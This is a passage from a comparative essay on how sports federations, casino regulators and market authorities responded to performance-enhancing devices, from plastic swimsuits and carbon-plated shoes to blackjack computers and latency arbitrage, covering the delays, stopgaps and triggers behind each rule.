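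Swimmers set 43 world records at Rome in 2009, and SwimSwam (2010) counted 147 for the whole year. For 2008, SwimSwam and the Associated Press both gave a total of 108, while Spurrell gives 105, including 79 set in the LZR suit.

FINA left all of these records standing. The general manager of the American team had suggested separate record lists for the new suits and the old. Athletics had set a precedent by restarting its javelin records after changing the javelin in the 1980s. FINA's executive director said that "the past we cannot change". By early 2026 swimmers had broken most of the records, but six men's and one women's remained. Spurrell attributes the imbalance to the ban, which uncovered much more of men's bodies than of women's.

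### How much did the suits help?

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect, partly because nobody can directly measure the resistance on a person who is swimming. Webb et al. (2014) explain that passive resistance, the resistance on a swimmer who is producing no propulsion, is easy to measure. But stroking and kicking increase resistance, and methods of estimating that increase produce very different results.

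Chatard and Wilson (2008), in *Effect of fastskin suits on performance, drag, and energy cost of swimming*, timed 14 competitive swimmers in different suits over six distances from 25 to 800 metres. Performance was on average 3.2% better in a full-body Fastskin than in a normal suit, and 1.8% better in a waist-to-ankle version. The results varied widely. The swimmers also knew what they were wearing, so confidence may account for some of the gain.

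Race results cover many more swimmers but do not isolate the suit's effect. Foster, James and Haake's *Influence of full body swimsuits on competitive performance* (2012) found that elite performance rose with each generation of suits, by up to 5.5% with the polyurethane suits of 2009. The gain was greatest in sprints and smaller for women than for men. Foster and colleagues suggested that stiff suits tired swimmers in longer races.

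*The effect of swimsuit resistance on freestyle swimming race time*, a computer simulation, estimated that the 2009 suits cut resistance by 4.8% on average. *The effect of swimsuit resistance on freestyle swimming race time* (2014) also found that each 1% cut in resistance shortens a freestyle race by about 0.47%. The saving in time would then be

4.8% × 0.47 ≈ 2.3%,

or about 1.1 seconds in a 100-metre race that takes 47 seconds. This method has a built-in assumption, however. The researchers simulated the times they would have expected in 2009 without the suits, then reduced the resistance until the simulation matched the real times. Any other cause of faster swimming would therefore appear as an effect of the suits.

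Biedermann improved by more than this average. He swam about four seconds faster in Rome than in Beijing, whereas a 2.3% improvement would have been less than two and a half seconds. Either the suit helped him more than it helped most swimmers, or he had also become a better swimmer.

Laboratory findings on whether the suits reduced drag are mixed. Trinidad Morales, Tamayo Fajardo and González-García (2019), in *High-Speed Swimsuits and Their Historical Development in Competitive Swimming*, review studies that found no significant reduction, one that found little or no effect from the LZR's welded seams, and several that found lower drag. One experiment, *Passive drag reduction using full-body swimsuits*, attributed the reduction to both the material and a change in body position. Stefani (2012), in *Olympic swimming gold*, argued that the suits contributed little to the improvement in Olympic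 times.

*Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* notes that better starting blocks and pools also arrived around 2008, although it too cites gains of 1.5% to 3.5% from the suits. New blocks cannot explain the further jump in 2009, because FINA used the Beijing blocks again in Rome. The suits probably improved times by a few percent, which is a large amount in a sport where hundredths of a second decide races.

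### The Vaporfly and the 40-millimetre limit

Athletics had a rule much like swimming's. It forbade shoes that gave "unfair assistance or advantage" and required shoes to be reasonably available to everyone. Nike's Vaporfly, which went on sale in 2017, combined a thick sole of light, springy foam with a curved carbon-fibre plate. All three medallists in the men's marathon at the 2016 Olympics had worn prototypes that other runners could not buy.

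Nike called the first model the Vaporfly 4%. The figure came from a University of Colorado experiment, led by Wouter Hoogkamer, in which 18 male runners tried a prototype and two established marathon shoes. Each runner had recently run 10 kilometres in under 32 minutes. They ran on a treadmill for five minutes at a time at 14, 16 and 18 kilometres an hour while the researchers measured how much oxygen they consumed and carbon dioxide they produced. The researchers added weights to the lighter shoes so that mass would not affect the comparison. The runners used about 4% less energy on average in the prototype, though individual savings ranged from under 2% to over 6%. Nike paid for the study and employed some of the researchers.

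A 4% saving in energy makes a runner less than 4% faster, because air resistance increases with speed. The men's marathon record fell by 2 minutes 22 seconds between 2016 and 2023, or about 1.9%, and the women's by 3 minutes 32 seconds, or about 2.6%. The women's record had not changed in the previous decade. These figures are consistent with the shoes helping, but records also depend on the runner, the course and the pacing.

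According to Spurrell, critics complained that runners under contract to other brands could not wear the best shoe. Swimmers had faced the same problem with suits in 2008. In October 2019 the Kenyan runner Eliud Kipchoge covered the marathon distance in under two hours at a specially arranged event, wearing a prototype of Nike's next model, the Alphafly.

On 31 January 2020, World Athletics, the sport's federation, announced a ban on shoes with soles thicker than 40 millimetres or with more than one rigid plate. From 30 April, a shoe also had to have been on open sale for four months before anyone could race in it. The Vaporfly remained legal. Within a week, Nike announced a retail version of the Alphafly with a sole just under the thickness limit.

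In July 2020 the federation extended the limits to the track, allowing soles up to 25 millimetres thick in races of 800 metres or more and 20 millimetres in shorter ones. From November 2024 it applied the 20-millimetre limit to every track race, while the limit for road races stayed at 40 millimetres. It also relaxed the rule on availability by letting athletes wear development shoes for a limited period, though not at the Olympics or world championships.

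Officials can enforce a limit on sole thickness. In September 2021 the Ethiopian runner Derara Hurisa finished first in the Vienna marathon, but organisers disqualified him because his soles were 50 millimetres thick.

### The spaghetti racket

Tennis acted much faster. Werner Fischer, a German horticulturist, had developed the double-strung "spaghetti" racket earlier in the 1970s. Its main strings lay in two layers, one on each side of the cross strings. Because they weren't woven through the cross strings, they could slide sideways when they hit the ball and snap back, which produced heavy spin. Plastic tubing on the strings, which gave the racket its name, increased the spin.

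The spaghetti racket reached top-level tennis in the summer of 1977. At the US Open, Mike Fishbach, a little-known American, used one to beat the former champion Stan Smith. Weeks later in France, the Romanian Ilie Năstase lost to a player with a spaghetti racket and then began using one himself. On 2 October he played with it in a final at Aix-en-Provence against Guillermo Vilas, who had won 46 matches in a row. Vilas lost the first two sets and walked off in protest.

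The International Tennis Federation imposed a temporary ban that same month. The rules of tennis had never defined a racket, so in 1978 the federation wrote a definition that required a flat hitting surface with strings woven together or bonded where they crossed. The definition made the ban permanent but still let manufacturers change the frame's size, shape and material.

It was easier for tennis to act quickly against spaghetti rackets because umpires could see the double strings, few professionals had come to depend on them, and no large manufacturer had big stocks of the rackets. FINA faced the opposite situation when it had to decide about 136 doubtful suits only weeks before a world championship.

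### Formula One's hot and cold engines

Opponents of the Fastskin had warned that swimming would come to resemble Formula One, where a driver's result depends heavily on engineers. Formula One accepts this dependence and awards one championship to the best driver and another to the best team. Its disputes are therefore more about whether a car meets the technical rules than about whether a machine should help.

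The 2026 dispute concerned the compression ratio, the volume inside a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom divided by the volume when it is at the top. An engine with a higher ratio gets more work from the same fuel. The governing body, the FIA, had lowered the maximum from 18 to 16 for the 2026 season. Its rules required inspectors to measure the ratio at ambient temperature, with the engine cold.

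Before the season began, rival manufacturers suspected that Mercedes had built an engine that met the limit when cold but exceeded it when running, because its parts expanded with heat. Mercedes insisted that the engine was legal. The change in volume needed is tiny. Each cylinder of a 1.6-litre, six-cylinder engine displaces about 267 cubic centimetres. If *V* is the space left above the piston at the top of its stroke, the ratio is

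(267 + *V*) / *V*.

A ratio of 16 requires *V* to be 267 / 15, or 17.8 cubic centimetres, and a ratio of 18 requires 267 / 17, or 15.7. Heat would therefore have to reduce *V* by about two cubic centimetres in each cylinder. In the idealised engine of physics textbooks, raising the ratio from 16 to 18 would yield about 2% more work from the same fuel, though a real engine would gain a different amount.

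Mercedes's rivals could cite a general requirement that cars comply with the rules at all times during a competition. Mercedes could reply that a limit means little without a method of measurement, and that the rules had stated one. At the end of February 2026, the FIA changed the test without declaring the engine illegal. From 1 June inspectors would measure engines both cold and at 130°C, and from 2027 only at 130°C. Any manufacturer that had relied on the cold test kept its advantage for the opening months of the season.

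### Why the outcomes differed

The rules depended more on what officials could measure than on the original concerns. People objected to the suits because they made swimmers faster, but FINA had no reliable test for that and its test for trapped air failed, so it regulated coverage, material and thickness. World Athletics limited the height of shoe soles because officials can measure it, although the foam's springiness matters too. Such limits are enforceable, but they still allow improvements that officials don't measure. Today's racing suits still compress the body, although the amended Rule 10.7, read literally, would forbid any suit that helps its wearer swim faster.

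Commercial ties probably slowed FINA down. It took Speedo's money, invited manufacturers to propose tests and considered their unsold stock. Even after the vote, it appointed the president of a swimwear company to represent athletes on its new scientific commission, according to the Associated Press' *FINA announces scientific commission for suits* (2009). World Aquatics now requires its independent expert to have had no links with suit manufacturers for five years. But sponsorship cannot explain everything, since Speedo criticised the ban when rivals had overtaken its suit.

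National advantage also explains some of the federations' responses. In 2008, when Speedo's suit was the fastest, Italy objected and USA Swimming was content. By July 2009, the fastest suits were Italian. The Americans proposed the ban, and the head of Italy's federation gave it a mixed reception, reminding his "Anglo-Saxon friends" that the mess had begun in January 2008. Each side pressed its argument hardest when its own swimmers were losing, though that does not make either argument wrong.

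Protests about the Fastskin faded when more swimmers could get it, as protests about clap skates had in speed skating. In June 2009, FINA promised that every swimmer in Rome would have access to the approved suits, but its members still voted for the ban five weeks later. By then, many people's main objection was that the suits changed swimming, even when everyone wore one. Phelps's coach noticed that swimmers were changing their strokes because they no longer had to work to stay afloat. Cost remains a barrier for swimmers without sponsors. Spurrell reports that leading suits cost $300 to $650 and often last for only two competitions, and that USA Swimming has banned such suits for children aged twelve and under.

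FINA could act on that objection only after deciding what a race was supposed to compare. In March 2009, a year after the LZR's launch, it described swimming as a sport "essentially based on the physical performance of the athlete". Spurrell argues that federations should work out such a vision of their sport before they approve new technology. Having one in 1999, when its only rule about costumes concerned decency, would have given FINA a reason to question the Fastskin. But FINA would still have had to decide how much help was too much. World Athletics has never said what share of a marathon time may come from the shoe, and it set a limit that the Vaporfly met.

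## What did rule-makers do while no rule applied?

Rule-makers and the businesses they supervised could act against a device before any rule named it. The four histories contain six kinds of stopgap, most of which limited the device's advantage without removing it.

| Stopgap | Example | Effect on the advantage | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge under an older offence | Bunco steering at Lake Tahoe, 1977 | Stopped one team for a while | The accused |
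| Exclusion | Nevada casinos refusing to deal to suspected players | Removed only players whom staff recognised | Excluded players, including some whom staff had misjudged |
| Confiscation | Casinos keeping players' computers | Ended when the player bought another | The owner |
| Local ban | Italy barring new suits from its 2008 championships | Removed it at home only | Local athletes, if they obeyed the ban abroad |
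| Voluntary restraint | Nasdaq and BATS dropping flash orders | Removed it for as long as the exchanges chose | The exchanges |
| Deliberate tolerance | FINA approving doubtful suits in June 2009 | Left it in place | Competitors without the device |

### Older offences and fair notice

The Lake Tahoe charges collapsed because the computers did not interfere with the game. Even with a better-fitting offence, prosecutors would still have faced the constitutional limit on vague criminal laws. Under two tests the Nevada Supreme Court set out in 2010, a criminal law is too vague if it does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that it encourages discriminatory enforcement. The second test guards against officials who pick a target and then look for an offence. At Lake Tahoe, the police charged the players before finding out what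 the computers did.

Schnell-Davis describes slot machine cases that the state lost because of this limit. Players of older mechanical machines had learned "handle-popping", a way of stopping the reels at a chosen position. In 1989 the Nevada Supreme Court held that the state's cheating law was too vague to cover it. The legislature had amended the fraud law to cover handle-popping, but the court found that law too vague as well, in 1991 and again in 1993. Unlike handle-poppers, users of blackjack computers never changed the result of the game, so a cheating charge against them would probably have been even weaker. These rulings came too late to have influenced prosecutors in 1977.

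Once Nevada passed its device law in 1985, people had fair notice that it covered computers. A trial judge found the law unconstitutionally vague, but the Nevada Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1987. It said that "device" might be unclear in some cases, but that nobody of ordinary intelligence could doubt that it included a computer.

A critic could reply that computer users needed no warning. They hid their machines and knew that casinos would throw them out. Many people in Nevada also assumed that hidden computers were illegal, so an arrest could hardly have surprised a player.

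The fact that players hid their computers doesn't prove that using them was illegal. Card counters also hid their counting, which was lawful, because a casino that recognised them could refuse to deal. Computer users had the same reason to hide, whether or not they were breaking the law. It was also unclear whether computers violated the spirit of the rules, since players could already do the same kind of calculation in their heads.

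The critic's argument is stronger when the penalty is light. The Nevada court said criminal laws need more certainty than civil ones. Knowing that the casino objects is enough warning for a player to be asked to leave, but not enough for the state to send him to prison.

### Exclusion in Nevada

In most US states, the owner of a place of amusement may turn away anyone for any reason that civil rights law does not forbid. Whetzel (1983), in *Gaming*, traces this power to the 1845 English case *Wood v. Leadbitter*, in which a racecourse had ejected a man with a ticket. The court held that his ticket was only a permission, which the owner could withdraw. Innkeepers had to serve everyone, but in 1977, in another of Uston's lawsuits, a federal appeals court decided that a casino hotel does not act as an innkeeper when it deals with gamblers.

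Exclusion suited casinos because they did not have to prove anything or even know how a player was winning. But it was weak against hidden computers, because staff had to suspect the player first, and Uston's Big Players gave them little reason to. In Las Vegas, an excluded player could also try the next casino.

Gambling and the Law's *Dealers Who Count Cards* complains that Nevada's Gaming Control Board did nothing to protect card counters from expulsion, harassment and physical attacks by casino staff. It also quotes an official reply that counting is legal, that casinos set their own dealing procedures, and that the board is not allowed to regulate when casinos shuffle.

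Nevada casinos could therefore have protected themselves by shuffling more often, which makes a record of the dealt cards useless. But shuffling takes time, and a casino earns nothing while the dealer shuffles. Whetzel cites estimates that the house has an edge of 0.5% to 1.5% over an average player and that an aggressive counter can gain an edge of 2.5% over the house. Suppose ordinary players at one table bet a total of $100 a round, the house edge is 1%, and the dealer completes 60 rounds an hour. The casino expects to win $60 an hour. If extra shuffling cuts the pace to 45 rounds, it expects $45. That $15 loss equals the cost of letting in a counter who bets an average of $10 a round:

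60 × $10 × 2.5% = $15.

Excluding the counter avoids both losses. A casino with the power to exclude therefore had little reason to change the game for everyone.

### *Uston v. Resorts*

New Jersey's casinos used the same power until the courts took it away. Uston began playing blackjack at Resorts International, an Atlantic City casino, in November 1978. The rules of the state's Casino Control Commission limited what a counter could gain at the time, but on 5 January 1979 the commission restricted reshuffling, which greatly improved counters' odds. On 30 January Resorts asked the commission's chairman whether it could remove counters. He answered that no statute or regulation prevented it, and Resorts barred Uston from its blackjack tables that same day.

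The commission upheld the exclusion, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1981, and the state's Supreme Court ruled for Uston on 5 May 1982. Justice Pashman (1982) wrote for a unanimous court in *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* that the Casino Control Act gave the commission sole authority over the rules of casino games, including methods of play. The commission had written the rules that favoured counters, and Uston had obeyed them, so a casino could not exclude him for counting cards.

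Although he didn't need to, Pashman also rejected the broader claim that owners may exclude anyone they like. He wrote that under New Jersey's common law, owners who open their property to the public may not exclude people unreasonably. A casino could still remove someone who was drunk, disorderly or a repeat petty offender.

The court did not decide whether the commission could ban card counters. Pashman noted that the Act required fair odds and maximum participation as well as healthy casinos, and that these aims could conflict. He warned that barring skilled players might weaken public confidence in the games, and that casinos would mistakenly exclude some people who were not counting.

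Excluding players became expensive for casinos when staff detained them instead of just refusing to deal to them. In a case before Judge Skillman, a jury found against the Boardwalk Regency casino and two of its employees. According to Whetzel, the four plaintiffs, whom the casino had suspected of counting cards, won $54,000 for false imprisonment. A federal court awarded another player $105,000.

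Shortly before the ruling, the commission prepared for defeat by proposing four alternative rules that would let casinos bar counters. The New Jersey Register (1982) published them on 17 May. Two gave excluded players a right to a hearing. Another was a single sentence giving casinos the right to exclude anyone from blackjack "since no person has a legal right to gamble". The commission expected little social effect because casinos were already excluding counters and the rules would "simply continue that practice".

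The commission changed the rules of blackjack instead. The Supreme Court had kept Uston away from the tables for 90 days to give the commission time to act, and later extended the order to 15 September. The new rules took effect that day, letting dealers reshuffle whenever they liked and limiting some bets. A former lawyer for the commission told Whetzel in February 1983 that shuffling at will had reportedly discouraged almost all counters, but that average players were suffering too. The commission had feared this result throughout the lawsuit. Courts later upheld shuffling at will, according to case notes under the heading Casino Control Commission in the state's administrative code.

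### Did losing this power lead to the device rule?

New Jersey's rule against computers at table games took effect on 5 December 1983, according to Casino Control Commission regulations, 19 months after *Uston v. Resorts*. Nevada's casinos may have been able to tolerate computers because they could turn players away. New Jersey's casinos had lost that power, which might explain why the state acted first.

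The wording of the May 1982 drafts gives this hypothesis some support. Three of them defined card counting as keeping track of cards to choose bets or plays, without requiring the player to do it unaided. Any of the three would therefore have let casinos bar a player who used a blackjack computer. The drafts were still pending when Whetzel wrote. The rule that followed later in 1983 covered only people who used machines, so it left players free to count cards in their heads.

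But by then casinos could also defend themselves by shuffling at will, which puts a blackjack computer's record of the cards out of date, just as it does a human counter's. This defence was incomplete, because a dealer who did not suspect a player had no reason to shuffle early, and Taft's last model could follow groups of cards through a shuffle. Still, the commission wrote the device rule more than a year after giving casinos a substitute for excluding players.

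New Jersey may also have acted early because its commission regulated almost everything. Its blackjack rules specified how loudly a dealer had to announce certain cards. The Casino Control Act required the commission to define the "devices permitted", though this may have meant mainly the casinos' own equipment. The device rule covered every table game, so it looks more like general regulation than a response to a dispute about blackjack.

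Nevada's legislative calendar also helps explain why it acted later than New Jersey. New Jersey's commission could issue a regulation itself, but Nevada acted through its legislature, which met in 1983 and not again until 1985. The legislature outlawed the devices in its first regular session after New Jersey's rule. The difference in casinos' powers might still help explain why Nevada's legislators did nothing in the three earlier sessions.

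Casinos' loss of the power to exclude players clearly explains the blackjack rules of September 1982, but the idea that it also led to the device rule remains a guess. The best evidence would be the commission's 1983 notice proposing the rule and the comments it received. A letter from a casino complaining that it could no longer eject computer users would strongly support the idea. A draft device rule from before the Uston litigation would be strong evidence against it. Researchers could also check whether states that limited casinos' power to exclude players adopted device laws sooner than other states.

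### The cheaper stopgaps

Confiscation cost casinos almost nothing, but it was a weak deterrent. Uston said that his team was $110,000 ahead after five weeks, and it never had more than eight computer operators. That is at least

$110,000 / (8 × 5) = $2,750

per operator per week before expenses. At the 1985 price of about $3,000, a confiscated computer would have cost an operator roughly one week's winnings. The casinos' right to keep the machines was also doubtful while the machines were legal. New Jersey settled that point in 1991, when its legislature made prohibited devices subject to forfeiture.

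A local ban works when people compete only under the body that imposes it. Italy's ban could not apply to the foreign swimmers its team had to race at the Olympics. A local ban can still give rule-makers time, as USA Swimming's did while the Fastskin was scarce.

A business loses income by restraining itself, so it has a reason to end the restraint early or never begin it. Two exchanges dropped flash orders when a ban seemed likely, but few roulette casinos closed betting early to defeat computers, presumably because late bets were profitable.

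Tolerating a new device has few drawbacks for a rule-maker at first. It is a deliberate choice only if officials know about the device, and the correspondence chess federation's early minutes do not show that its officials knew about engines. Tolerating engines did little harm to fairness in chess, since most players could afford one. In swimming, tolerance made a later ban harder because manufacturers had built up stocks of plastic suits.

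### When a stopgap delays a rule

A stopgap can delay a rule if it satisfies the people rule-makers listen to. Gambling and the Law's *Dealing With Card-Counters* notes that players have no organisation or spokespeople, while regulators hear regularly from casino executives and their lawyers. It also calls it doubtful that counters have ever bankrupted a well-run casino. In Nevada, excluding counters kept casinos' losses bearable and put most of the burden on players, whom legislators seldom heard from. The SEC's ban on flash orders may have stalled for a similar reason.

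Public failure can speed up rule-making, but the failure at Lake Tahoe was public knowledge by 1979 and Nevada still took six more years to ban the computers. Its casinos could no longer rely on the criminal law, but they could still exclude players and take their machines. In New Jersey, the Supreme Court took away casinos' power to exclude players and set a date after which Uston could return. The commission had new blackjack rules in force by that date.

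A rule-maker can also set its own deadline. Three of New Jersey's four draft rules on card counters would have expired after twelve months, so the commission would have had to decide again whether casinos should keep the power to exclude them. Nevada had no such deadline, so its legislature could leave the question alone as long as the casinos did not complain.

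## How long did the rules take, and what set them off?

Nevada's device law took effect 24 years after Thorp and Shannon first took their computer into a casino, 19 years after Thorp disclosed it, eight years after the detentions at Lake Tahoe, and 53 days after six senators introduced the bill. The table lists the same kinds of events for the other cases, with the time from each event to the rule taking effect in brackets.

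| Case | First use | Public disclosure | Official notice | Trigger | Rule adopted | Rule in force | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino computers, Nevada | 1961 (24 years) | 1966 (19 years) | May 1977 (8 years) | Casinos' request, May 1985 (53 days from bill) | 30 May 1985 | 1 July 1985 | Ban |
| Casino computers, New Jersey | Unknown | 1966 (17 years) | Unknown | Unknown | 1983 | 5 December 1983 | Ban |
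| Roulette computers, Britain | Unknown | 1966 | March 2004 (3½ years, if the offence applies) | Unclear | 2005 | September 2007 | Unfinished: a broad cheating offence that may not cover them |
| Engines, ICCF | Unknown | By 1996 | Unknown | Unknown | By 2023 | By 2023; explicit from January 2026 | Acceptance |
| Flash orders, US | Unknown | By 2009 | By September 2009 | Unknown | Proposed September 2009 | None | Unfinished after 17 years |
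| Latency arbitrage, IEX | Unknown | By spring 2014 (2 years or more) | By spring 2014 (2 years or more) | IEX's application, August 2015 (10 months) | 17 June 2016 | 17 June 2016 | Redesign |
| Latency arbitrage, other US exchanges | Unknown | By spring 2014 | By spring 2014 | None | None | None | Unfinished |
| Fastskin, swimming | Unknown | October 1999 (days) | October 1999 (days) | Makers' presentation (days) | 8 October 1999 | 8 October 1999 | Acceptance |
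| Plastic suits, swimming | February 2008 (23 months) | February 2008 (23 months) | February 2008 (23 months) | Probably the failed test for trapped air, June 2009 (6 months) | 24 July 2009 | 1 January 2010 | Ban |
| Thick-soled shoes, athletics | August 2016 (3 years 8 months) | 2017 (about 3 years) | Unknown | Probably Kipchoge's run, October 2019 (6 months) | 31 January 2020 | In full, 30 April 2020 | Limit |
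| Spaghetti racket, tennis | Summer 1977 at top level (months) | Summer 1977 (months) | By October 1977 (weeks) | Vilas's walk-off, 2 October 1977 (weeks) | October 1977 | October 1977 | Ban |
| Compression ratio, Formula One | Alleged, 2026 | Before the 2026 season (3 months or more) | By February 2026 (3 months or more) | Rivals' suspicions | End of February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Tighter limit |

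A case is unfinished if no rule on the advantage is known to be in force. It has no delay yet, and recording one as zero would imply that the rule-maker acted immediately, while recording it as infinite would assume that it never will. Germany's 2013 law and the European Union's MiFID II are missing because no clear starting event is known for either.

Some of these dates are uncertain. Engadget's *Gaming the system* (2013) notes that *Beat the Dealer* described the roulette computer only in broad terms. In the book, Thorp wrote that he had won a fictional $8,000 in an hour on a basement wheel, but that electronic problems had so far prevented large-scale use in casinos, which could have reassured casino managers. The delay falls to 16 years if counted from the mathematics Thorp published in 1969, and to six if counted from the 1979 *Gambling Times* articles he lists. New Jersey's 17-year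 figure is too high, because the state had no legal casinos for most of that time. Uston was playing there by November 1978, five years before the rule.

No delay can be computed for the ICCF, because it is unclear when its tolerance of engines became permission.

Sports federations acted sooner after first use than Nevada did, largely because spectators and officials can see a suit or a racket and so learn about it soon after someone first uses it. In Nevada, officials didn't get hold of one of the computers until 16 of the 24 years had passed, and secrecy doesn't explain the eight years after that.

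### Five possible triggers

Five kinds of event might have prompted rule-makers to act: losses to an organised incumbent, cheap commercial sale, a public crisis, visible damage to records or results, and proof that the old rules had failed. The next table shows which had occurred by the time each rule-maker acted, or which have occurred so far if it has not acted.

| Case | Organised losers | Cheap sale | Public crisis | Damaged results | Old rules failed | Outcome |
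|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Ban |
| New Jersey | Unknown | Yes | No | No | Yes, in Nevada | Ban |
| Britain | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Yes | Unfinished |
| ICCF | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Not tried | Acceptance |
| Flash orders | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Unfinished |
| Latency arbitrage | Divided | No | Yes | Hidden | Yes | Redesign at IEX, otherwise unfinished |
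| Fastskin | No | No | No | Not yet | Not tried | Acceptance |
| Plastic suits | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Ban |
| Shoes | Yes | On sale, price unclear | No | Yes | Not tried | Limit |
| Spaghetti racket | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Ban |
| Formula One | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Tighter limit |

In most of the cases that ended in a ban or a limit, those who lost out were organised. Casinos, suit makers and engine makers are few and know whom to ask for a rule. But their losses did little to bring about a rule until somebody asked for one. Harrah's guards caught a player with a computer in 1977, and the casino's spokesman asked the legislature for a law eight years later, in 1985. In share trading, the large investors who paid for the speed race could not agree that they were losing.

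Selling the machines cheaply helped lead to a ban in Nevada but made it easier for the ICCF to accept them in correspondence chess. Each blackjack computer sold at $3,000 added to the casinos' possible losses, because blackjack players compete against the house. Correspondence players compete against each other, so each engine sold brought them closer to equality.

The only real crisis, the Flash Crash of May 2010, led to rules on crashes but not on latency arbitrage. *Flash Boys* later drew public attention to everyday speed trading and prompted several investigations, but no ban.

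Plastic suits, shoes and spaghetti rackets had all distorted results before rule-makers acted on them. Distorted results did not always lead to a rule, though. Swimmers in the Fastskin set most of the world records at the Sydney Olympics, and FINA left the suit alone for years. FINA's members voted to ban plastic suits before the races at Rome in 2009 began, so the 43 records set there are a poor explanation for the ban. The racing only helped bring forward the date the ban took effect.

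Old rules failed in most of the cases, including all the unfinished ones, so failure alone cannot have been enough to produce new rules. The later history of the casino laws supports this. In the early 1990s, players began using computers to predict video poker machines. Ron Harris, an engineer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, helped convict one of them, Leo Weeks, who received 200 hours of community service and had to repay his winnings. Schnell-Davis reports that the light sentence frustrated Harris, who then wrote prediction programs for keno, a game in which players bet on the numbers a machine will draw.

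In December 1994 Harris ran a program on a computer elsewhere while an accomplice in a Las Vegas casino read cards to him over the telephone. The accomplice won $10,000. Nevada filed no charges, because officials thought they had too little evidence and the accomplice had carried no predictive device. A month later the pair won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. New Jersey could charge them under its device law, but the penalty was about the same as for a traffic ticket.

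New Jersey raised the penalty in 2002, seven years later. Nevada waited until 2011, more than 16 years, to extend its law to people who help others use a device. The casinos prompted that revision by asking to use devices of their own. In 2010, state officials had hesitated to approve a poker game containing a little artificial intelligence because it seemed to break the device law. The industry began lobbying soon after, and the legislature revised the law within about a year. It acted much faster on the casinos' problem than it had on the law's public failure in the Harris case, though Harris did serve two years in prison for other cheating, so legislators may have seen no urgent need to fix the law for cases like his.

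### Why harm is often not enough

Political scientists have studied a similar puzzle, which is why many disasters cause great harm but change no law. In 1984, John Kingdon described policy-making as three streams that have to meet. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises them: officials must recognise a problem, somebody must have developed a workable proposal, and the political conditions must allow its adoption. Harm supplies the problem, but not the proposal or the political conditions.

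Nevada had its problem by 1977 but no tested proposal until the end of 1983, when New Jersey's regulation took effect. The regulation prohibited devices that helped a player to project an outcome, keep track of cards, analyse probabilities or analyse playing strategy. Nevada's act lists the same four uses in the same order, and both texts exempt devices that the state's gaming commission permits. Nevada's drafters almost certainly worked from New Jersey's wording, which was not available until the 1985 session. The law was also politically easy to pass, since the casinos wanted it and no organised group opposed it.

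Latency arbitrage was a recognized problem with a proposed solution, but the solution lacked political support. Budish and colleagues had worked out how an exchange could trade in batches, but exchanges earned money by selling speed, and investors disagreed about the harm. In the spring of 2009, FINA had public complaints and the will to restrict swimsuits, but its proposal was hard to apply because it could not measure how much air a suit trapped. Brookings describes the strongest proposals as technically viable and easy to implement, and a textile-only rule came closer to that than a test for trapped air.

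Kingdon calls a shock that pushes a problem onto the agenda a "focusing event". DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, use a stricter definition by the political scientist Thomas Birkland: an event that is sudden and fairly rare, harms an identifiable place or group (or shows that it could), and becomes known to policy-makers and the public at almost the same time. The Flash Crash meets this definition. The arrests at Lake Tahoe do not, because the authorities took about six months to learn what the boxes were and most of the public heard about them only in 1979. Latency arbitrage fits even less well, because the average race in London was worth about £2 and the total emerged only when researchers obtained the exchange's private messages. DeLeo and colleagues call this kind of evidence an indicator, a measure that documents a problem gradually, and note that indicators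 often fail to attract attention on their own.

Even a dramatic event may do little by itself. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan, who found that single events tend not to lead to new policy, which is more likely after repeated experience, sometimes including that of neighbouring jurisdictions. They also point out that how people explain an event limits the solutions they consider. Regulators treated the Flash Crash as a failure of stability, so they wrote rules to keep markets stable rather than a rule against sniping, which would have addressed a different complaint.

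In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that outrage at the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up oil spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, because its effects were harder to see and nuclear politics were already polarised. The tennis case resembles the oil spill on a tiny scale. Everyone at Aix-en-Provence could see the double strings and watch Vilas walk off, and no powerful group defended the racket.

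This research explains old cases better than it forecasts new ones. Birkland calls these shocks "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that their effects vary over time and between fields. Anyone looking back therefore risks finding a focusing event behind every rule and forgetting similar events that no rule followed. Much of the evidence also comes from governments, but sports federations need less agreement than parliaments, and their governing committees can act within weeks.

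### What decided the form of the response?

One possible explanation is that some advantages are easier to detect than others. Tennis officials could see a spaghetti racket and athletics officials can measure a sole, but chess officials can only infer that a player used an engine. A correspondence player writing for Suffolk Chess calls bans on engines unenforceable and considers the ICCF's acceptance of them the only practical solution, although he refuses to copy a computer's moves himself.

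But casinos also had great trouble detecting computers, and Nevada banned them anyway. It could threaten players with prison, which partly makes up for a low chance of catching them. Suppose a player wins $2,750 a week, roughly what each of Uston's operators brought in by his account, and has a 1% chance of arrest in any week. To outweigh the winnings, the penalty must cost the player more than

$2,750 / 0.01 = $275,000.

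Losing a $3,000 computer falls far short of that, but a prison sentence of one to ten years might be enough. A chess federation can take away games, titles and membership, which are worth far less than $275,000 to an amateur. Amateurs also gain little from cheating, which may be why the CCLA still thinks a ban is worthwhile. Detection therefore has to be considered together with the penalties a rule-maker can impose.

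It also mattered who lost. In Nevada the losers were licensed businesses, and the legislature passed a criminal law to protect them. The many investors who pay slightly wider spreads hardly notice, and they got no ban. In correspondence chess, the loser is another player, who can buy the same engine. Swimsuit makers changed sides as their products moved ahead or fell behind, so FINA heard complaints from different companies at different times.

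A contest's purpose gives the rule-maker a reason to prefer one response to another. FINA banned plastic suits after describing swimming as essentially a test of the athlete's physical performance. Markets exist partly to let people trade cheaply, and fast dealers can help with that, so a general ban on speed would have removed something useful. IEX's speed bump was a narrower response that protected pegged orders and let fast firms keep trading. Correspondence chess has two plausible purposes. The Suffolk player enjoys trying to discover the truth about positions, and an engine can help with that, while a player who wants a test of unaided skill has reason to prefer the CCLA's Traditional events.

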